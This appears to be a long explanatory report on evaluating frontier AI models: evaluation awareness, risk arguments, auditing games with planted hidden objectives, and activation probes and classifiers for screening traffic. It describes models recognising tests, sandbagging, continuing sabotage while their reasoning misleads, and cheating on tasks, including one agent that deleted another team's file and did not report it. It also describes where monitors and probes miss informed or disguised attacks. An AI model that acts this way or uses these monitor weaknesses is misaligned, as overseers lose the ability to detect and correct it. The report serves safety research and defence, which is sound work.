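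The second case is more worrying, and there is some evidence for it. When Mythos Preview clearly stated that it suspected a test, the scenario was usually either among the most extreme, such as one in which a hostile AI had stolen the model, or designed in a way that revealed it was a test. Everyday scenarios are more convincing but give the model fewer chances to do great harm.

An outside partner tested whether early versions of the model would undermine AI safety research, and found no case of them doing so unprompted. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of those runs. But when the partner asked it to tell real work from test transcripts, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The partner advised caution about the finding of no unprompted cases, because a model that can recognise a test may do so without mentioning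 it.

### Using interpretability to find and suppress awareness

Anthropic looked in Mythos Preview's activations for unstated awareness of being tested. One method used a second model trained to describe activations in words, similar to the approach that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published. From this evidence, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview internally considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

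Anthropic regards 29% as low enough that, with its other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model. It had not applied the measurement to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether awareness is rising. The model that writes the descriptions can also invent details, and Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that recur.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, so researchers check for an effect using steering, which alters the model's activations as it runs. They first find a pattern that corresponds to suspecting a test, for example by comparing activations on prompts that do and do not look like tests. They then suppress the pattern, repeat the audit and see whether the scores get worse.

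In 2025, Anthropic had suppressed the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it suspected a test in about 13% of audit transcripts. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The ordinary audit had therefore somewhat understated how often Mythos Preview cooperated with misuse. There was less sign that it had distorted results for the behaviours most relevant to an agent acting against its developer.

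Anthropic did not use steering in its most realistic sessions, which used real tools, and it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. Steering can also have unexpected effects. In a related experiment, Anthropic studied a session in which an earlier version of the model had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, but so did moderately strengthening it, because the model then refused more often. If a feature can push behaviour in either direction, a small change in behaviour after suppressing the model's awareness of being tested does not prove that this awareness was unimportant.

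Unstated evaluation awareness remained a problem in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it does not always state. Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic again noted "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness.

### The argument that risk is low

The *Alignment Risk Update* accompanied the system card and assessed whether the model's own actions could contribute to serious harm later. Its argument has two parts, because the model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, but higher than for previous models.

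For the first part, Anthropic argues that its training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent hidden goals, that neither the audit nor internal use revealed any, and that the model is too poor at keeping secrets to have hidden them throughout. For the second, it argues that monitors would probably catch an attempt, that security measures would hinder it, and that staff could reverse most of the damage if they acted soon enough.

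Anthropic applied this reasoning to six ways the model could do harm and rated each protective factor:

| Possible harm | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: staff check its work. Weak: training rewards good work |
| A few well-chosen acts against safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Weak: staff check its work |
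| Hidden weaknesses in code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate: ordinary security |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak | Weak: better checks in future |
| Copying a model to an outside server | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: limited harm it could do there. Weak: security |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Weak | Weak | Moderate: unlikely to use the copy for harm. Weak: staff would notice the computing power |

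Anthropic rated none of the factors strong, so the conclusion depends on combining them. The most important is the evidence that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm, which is the only factor rated moderate for five of the six harms. That evidence relies heavily on internal use, which is Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness. A model can recognise an invented scenario as a test, but in internal use the work is real, so there is no test to recognise.

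The claim that the model is bad at acting covertly supports both parts of the argument. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. When Anthropic told the model to act only if confident, it attempted only one of the tasks and succeeded at it about 35% of the time, though the same instruction made it do worse in another test.

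If these tests underestimate the model, both parts of the argument weaken together, so this is a possible common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model would attempt serious harm and a 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, for a combined risk of 0.1%. If the model is better at concealment than the tests showed, so that the true figures are 5% and 50%, the combined risk is 2.5%, 25 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not closely match the harms in question and that it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.

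In tests, monitoring worked well against ordinary attempts but poorly against an informed attacker. Anthropic's current monitor flagged 97% of the SHADE-Arena attempts in which the model reasoned at length, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human tester found. A second stage selects which flags a researcher sees. In a small test, it forwarded four of five planted transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. It also failed to forward two real incidents in which the model had mass-deleted computing jobs by accident.

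Anthropic adds that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes many independent opportunities to attack and uses the attack rate that maximizes the chance of exactly one attempt. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of no attempt, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. Anthropic is right that "none or at least two" is more likely than exactly one. But a model that attacks at all does so only once in 58% of cases, so the calculation does not support the claim that it would probably attack again. That claim does hold at higher attack rates; with an average of three attempts, a model that attacks at all does so at least twice in 84% of cases.

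Anthropic accepts that offline monitoring is also the wrong protection against irreversible harm, so it has to rely on its blocking measures in those cases. It had not tested its internal sandboxes and action filters against the six harms.

### What outside reviewers doubted

A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the offline monitoring and found several new weaknesses. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has fixed some of the new ones. It expects Mythos Preview not to exploit the rest because the model has no information about them. Anthropic concedes that its protections rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". This is a reasonable temporary defence against a model that guesses badly, but it would fail if details of the weaknesses reached a later model's training data.

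The partner that tested for interference with safety research also placed an early version of Mythos Preview in the middle of work that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. A later version did so in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outputs did not match its written reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. A model would rarely start from such a position in real use, but these results are a reason not to rely on its written reasoning alone.

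The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the comparison with a mountain guide. Climbers can avoid the mountain, whereas the institute likens people to passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. It also argues that greater capability has made the model harder to monitor and evaluate.

The argument already had less support than the one Anthropic made two months earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", partly because that model had limited ability to carry out long software tasks. By April, Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task the six harms required if nobody monitored it and it could keep retrying.

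At publication on 7 April, Anthropic said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later it narrowed the claim to significant improvement on at least the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the incidents had just shown that testing can miss a kind of failure altogether.

### Comparing models from different companies

Most developers test their own models with their own scenarios, which makes the results hard to compare. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs models from many developers through the same 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

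*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The scores for the two Claude models and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

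| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large gaps are informative, because a model that cheats in half of its runs needs much closer supervision than one that cheats in 1%. The small gaps are less reliable. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer should check the particular model rather than rely on the developer's name.

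Shared tests do not eliminate evaluation awareness. Keeping the items private stops a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise the style of a test. A benchmark can also miss cheating. In its study of cheating on cybersecurity tests, AISI used an AI monitor to find cases and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds.

A low cheating rate doesn't measure how much damage each case does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because stronger models may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. A company choosing an agent should therefore consider both the cheating rate and what the agent will be able to delete, send or change.

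## Audits of models with a hidden objective

When auditors find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they cannot tell whether it is sound or whether they missed something. To get around this, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a known fault into a model and ask investigators who do not know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the fault, they can measure how often a tool finds it. The company with the database agent could not measure this for its deception check.

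### The 2025 game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic established the format for these audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four human teams investigated one model, and three found its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a study that built on that exercise.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this and to conceal it, in three stages:

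1. They trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models.
2. They trained it to give answers that exploit those biases, partly through reinforcement learning.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The resulting behaviour looks like a set of unrelated quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An investigator can list dozens of these quirks and still miss the objective that connects them.

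In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They left five biases out of the second stage, and the model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits. After the third stage, an automated questioner almost never got the model to mention the biases, even when the questioner knew the secret.

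Less direct black-box methods failed as well. In the original study, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something relevant in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely did so in 11.4%. In the replication, these methods almost never revealed anything relevant. But inside the rebuilt model, the researchers found a single feature that was active when the model exploited many different biases and when it read the documents about them. An investigator needs this kind of link between these biases. However, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and nobody tested whether it would have led a blind team to the hidden objective.

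### Replaying the game with AI agents

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because it then knows the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools reliably. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that replayed the 2025 game. A single agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

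Interpretability and training-data search were the most important tools. The interpretability tools worked by helping the agent trace odd behaviour to the documents that had caused it. This reliance on training data is a serious limitation, because outside auditors rarely have access to it, and an objective that arises by accident may not come from any particular document.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version of the game in which auditors examined a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 without access to its training data. Auditors with earlier interpretability tools won less than 3% of the time. With a natural language autoencoder, the method from the first section that describes activations in words, they did better but still won only 12% to 15% of the time.

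### AuditBench

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through synthetic documents describing it. They then trained each version to conceal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

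Concealment training made the models less likely to admit their behaviour. In a shorter account of the project, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that before this training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of test conversations, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9%. The stronger method of concealment training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

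The investigator is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always talk to the model it is auditing, and the researchers varied its extra tools across 13 set-ups. It audited each model 16 times with each set-up.

| Tool | What the investigator gets | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The model's continuation of an answer that the investigator has begun | Black-box |
| User sampling | Messages the model writes in the user's place | Black-box |
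| Text completion | The model's continuation of plain text, outside any chat | Black-box |
| Petri | Summaries and transcripts from an automated audit | Black-box |
| Steering | Answers from the model with altered activations | White-box |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | White-box |
| Activation oracle | Answers from a second model trained to interpret activations | White-box |
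| Logit lens | Words that the model's intermediate activations point towards | White-box |

The first three black-box tools also come in "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.

The investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs with conversation alone in the March 2026 results. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same test in April and reported 44% for the best earlier white-box tool, 53% for the best black-box tool, which was scaffolded, and 59% for its own method. That method trains a small add-on, using models with known planted behaviours, that makes a model describe what it has learned. It requires access to the model's weights (the network's parameters), but its output is ordinary text.

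The scoring behind these rates is lenient for every tool, because the investigator can submit up to ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. A developer auditing a real model would have to check all ten, and with a 53% success rate, the hidden behaviour would be absent from the list nearly half the time.

How the researchers trained the models affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but in only 22.2% on those trained on conversations with stronger concealment. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

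The best tool also depends on the behaviour. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the easiest group of models, the investigator found this behaviour once in 16 runs by conversation alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder and 14 times with an activation oracle. It found the behaviour 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, so the internal tools helped but were not necessary.

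Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes messages in the user's place, helped the investigator find this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, while no white-box tool helped. The model often wrote as a user who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

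### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Some tools produce clear evidence of the planted behaviour when the researchers test them separately, but don't make the investigator more successful. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Investigators often fail to use the tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. With prefilling, the investigator often began the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions do better partly because the helper model makes these choices.

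A tool can also distract investigators. Those who received Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and in half of these runs they asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have. In the easiest group of models, access to Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points compared with conversation alone, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

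Finally, evidence of a hidden objective is easier to recognise once you know the objective. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for it. Investigators can also misread black-box evidence. Petri described another model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

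These failures are partly due to the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. A stronger model might get more from a long list of features. The results are therefore better evidence about which tools help this investigator than about how much information each tool contains.

### Games that include innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Two smaller auditing games included such models.

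AISI ran an audit on sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, some with odd behaviours meant to mislead. A second team had up to 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and activation probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three innocent models. Tossing a coin for each model would give a result that bad or worse about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the team was worse than guessing, but it isn't evidence of skill either.

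The black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. The probes did better, correctly pointing to deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team caught the sandbagger it had missed, though it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving it was there.

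*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. One researcher used about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor to classify three saboteurs and two innocent models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its summary of thousands of them obscured this evidence because the innocent models also misbehaved in various ways.

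The task was easier than AISI's because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide or to recognise tests. One disabled a safety monitor it was supposed to repair, and anyone reading the transcript could see this. An audit may never trigger a narrow behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box audits almost never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

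### What the methods cost

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Main cost of each audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Ordinary chat | None | The investigator's time |
| Scaffolded user sampling or text completion | Control of the raw text the model continues | A helper model to write prompts | Up to 100 short replies per use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights | Training the autoencoder and labelling its features | Sorting relevant features from irrelevant ones |
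| Natural language autoencoder | Weights | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Hundreds of tokens for every activation |
| Introspection adapter | Weights | About 600 models with known planted behaviours | A set of questions to the adapted model |
| Training on a correct answer | Permission to train the model | One worked example | A training run and a repeat of the tests |

Outsiders cannot always use black-box tools. Ordinary chat services usually do not let customers control the raw text, so an outside auditor would need the developer's help to use some of AuditBench's best tools. But anyone can download the weights of open models, and ready-made sparse autoencoders exist for some of these models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

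Creating the introspection adapter takes substantial resources, but one adapter can check many models derived from the same original. It therefore suits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and wants to screen the results. The adapter is less suited to finding faults in the original model. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours before training the adapter instead of afterwards, the rate at which it revealed them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. On the rebuilt 2025 model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them.

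AISI's team had up to 240 person-hours to audit five models and Anthropic's researcher had two hours, but these figures are hard to compare because the difference mostly reflects how well the models hid their behaviour. An audit with only enough time to catch a model that sabotages openly could easily miss one that hides its sabotage.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces in the activations that make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find by examining the model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that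 models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. Their success rate fell to 16.3% on new models trained on the original models' answers, although these showed the quirk as often as the originals. It fell to 10.8% on models that had acquired the quirk as part of a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise. The internal tools generally did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk, but such a version may not exist for a fault that developed gradually during training.

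Planting a hidden objective carelessly can also put black-box tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined published models whose creators had trained them to answer only yes or no about whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reason. An auditor can learn little by talking to such a model, so a comparison based on it would unfairly favour tools that inspect its internals.

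Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and audited 163 of them. All three internal tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but steering made their results slightly worse for the age bias. Auditors without internal tools did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so the value of internal tools depends partly on how much a model's outputs already reveal.

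A more direct approach is to study behaviour that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for surprising answers and then edit the prompt to find out what caused them. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the original names had misled the model. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, and researchers can test tools against the measured change.

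Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in auditing games. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. This negative result is more convincing because the team includes people who helped develop two of the three tools.

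The experiment does not settle how well the tools find secrets, because none of the models had learned to hide anything and the agent had to explain visible behaviours rather than discover hidden ones. Unlike a real auditor, the agent also could not edit prompts or alter activations.

### Two readings of the evidence

Behavioural tools performed best in the largest comparison, even though narrow training probably made the planted behaviours easier to detect from the model's internals. They also take less work to prepare, and their evidence is easier to check because an auditor can repeat a suspicious conversation with one detail changed. On naturally occurring behaviour, tools that examine the internals gave no measurable improvement over reading the transcript.

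Supporters of internal tools can reply that AuditBench also favours the black-box tools that did best on it. User sampling revealed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers because the model generated the kind of user that appeared in its training, and a fault that emerged from varied training might leave no such clue. Internal tools also did best where behaviour was least informative. Natural language autoencoders raised the success rate at least fourfold in the auditing game where auditors had no access to training data, and AISI's probes pointed to a sandbagging model whose answers looked like those of a weaker model.

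The second reading is more persuasive for models that hide their objectives well, but it rests on a few small experiments with many failures. The first is better supported for audits that developers can carry out today. Both are consistent with Nanda's case for using interpretability alongside other methods. An auditor with a limited budget should probably start with scaffolded black-box tools and turn to internal ones if the model's odd habits have no obvious common cause or there is reason to suspect concealment. Any hypothesis drawn from the internal tools then needs a behavioural test.

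## Activation probes and text-reading classifiers on live traffic

A company that serves millions of conversations a day cannot examine each one closely, and it has only seconds to stop an answer that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. An activation probe can check every conversation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. This makes it the monitor that needs the least computation on live traffic, although in an audit, tools that examine a model's internals usually take more work than talking to the model.

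### How a probe scores text

To build a probe, engineers collect example texts and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the examples through the model and record its activations, often from a single layer (one stage of the network's computation). They then fit a weight for each activation, adjusting the weights until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. In use, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

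z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant that moves every score up or down. The second line turns z into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model has only three activations, and training has produced the weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5, with b at −2.

| Request | Activations | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the customer list to a stranger | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
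| Sort the customer list by city | 0.4, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 2 = −2.2 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first request, and at 0.8 it flags neither. Engineers choose the threshold using labelled examples held out of training, for instance by taking the lowest threshold at which the probe flags no more than 1% of the harmless texts.

A real probe scores every token, so it also needs a way to combine the scores. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones that score 4 each, and the rest score −2. The average is −1.97, so the probe lets the prompt through. Taking the highest score would catch it, but then a single odd token can cause a false alarm, and longer prompts are more likely to contain one. A compromise is to average over short stretches and take the highest average.

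### Classifiers that read the text

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it, as auto mode's classifier does with an agent's actions. Engineers can write and edit this model's policy in ordinary language, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples to detect a new kind of harm. The second model also doesn't need the first model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model can't access.

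The drawback is that the second model has to process the whole conversation itself. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku would add about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

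### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. This target is broader than misuse, since most people who ask medical questions mean no harm. The training data were activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. The researchers tested the probes on six other collections that were not used in training, including medical records and tool-using conversations.

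The main probe scored a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion needed by a language model with 8 billion parameters. This comparison excludes the computation needed to produce the activations, which is fair only if the company is already running the large model that produces them.

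The probes performed unevenly on unfamiliar text. They beat every text-reading monitor except the 70-billion-parameter one on a collection of adversarial prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on posts about mental health, which McKenzie and colleagues could not explain. Single words also caused the main probe to misclassify text. For example, it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the results significantly, so a company should label some of its own traffic before relying on a probe trained elsewhere. The test texts were no longer than about 4,000 tokens, which is short for an agent's session.

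### Prompts of up to a million tokens

Google DeepMind found that long prompts were a serious problem for its probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that buried a request in up to a million tokens of code. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read and judge the same prompts.

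| | Simple averaging probe | Probe the team selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

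The simple probe missed almost every long attack because it averaged over the whole prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe did worse than Flash on attacks that unfolded over several messages, missing 26% compared with Flash's 14%. It did better on requests disguised with published jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. But it missed 42% of the disguised requests written by another AI model, twice Flash's rate. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

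The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model reader. Its overall error was slightly higher than Flash's when a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A company with fewer users and higher stakes might choose different weights, which could change which monitor scores best.

### Screening first, reading second

Even a 1% false positive rate is too high for a monitor that blocks conversations without further review. Suppose one exchange in a thousand is harmful, and a probe with that false positive rate catches 43% of the harmful ones. In a million exchanges, it would flag 430 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

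A cascade avoids this by having the probe screen every exchange and passing the ones it flags to a text-reading classifier that needs more compute. A false alarm from the probe then uses a little extra computing time and the user never notices it, so engineers can set a low threshold that catches more of the harmful exchanges.

The cost of a cascade for N exchanges is:

N × (cost of probe + escalation rate × cost of reader)

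Suppose a text-reading classifier costs $0.002 per exchange and a probe costs a millionth of that. A company has one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The probe escalates 2% of them, or 20,000, to the classifier, including 90 of the harmful ones. The classifier flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Cost | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
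|---|---|---|---|
| Reader checks everything | $2,000 | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Probe alone | $0.002 | 90 | About 19,900 |
| Probe, then reader | $40 | About 86 | About 200 |

The cascade costs a fiftieth as much as running the text-reading classifier on every exchange, and it raises far fewer false alarms. However, it misses the ten harmful exchanges that the probe did not escalate, and a better classifier would not catch them because it would never receive them.

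The estimate of 200 false alarms is probably too low, because it assumes that escalated exchanges are no harder for the reader to classify than others. Many of them will be legitimate questions about security or chemistry. If the reader wrongly flagged 14% of them, as Flash did with harmless security questions, the cascade would flag nearly 2,800 harmless exchanges. The company should therefore measure the reader's error rate on escalated traffic rather than on a random sample.

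The first stage has to be very cheap. If the company replaced the probe with a small language model at a third of the reader's price, and that model escalated 10% of exchanges, the bill would be $867, with the first stage accounting for 77% of it.

Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a text-reading classifier. With Flash as that classifier, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run. Its error was lowest when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it sent more. These differences in error are small relative to the measurement uncertainty, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

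### Anthropic's combined system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor to Anthropic's first system. It looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses activations from every layer scores each token while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

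final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × reader score

The final score is a weighted sum of the white-box probe's score and the black-box reader's score, so the reader does not simply overrule the probe. If the probe gives 3 and the reader gives −2, the final score is 0.75, which would still count as harmful with a threshold of zero.

Combining a probe with a text reader helps because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared the monitors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, none of whom had contributed training data. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. With the probe alone, attackers succeeded about 1.4% of the time, a rate nearly as low as with the Haiku reader. The probe and the reader together did better than either alone, and better than two text readers together. The two text readers' scores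 were more closely correlated, as expected of monitors that make similar mistakes.

These tests cut off each conversation at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the probe would have the problem with long inputs that Google DeepMind found. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text-reading classifiers did, but this matters less when one of those classifiers checks what the probe flags.

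Anthropic then hired people to attack several versions of the system and look for serious weaknesses. A weakness counted as serious if an attack using it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate readers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
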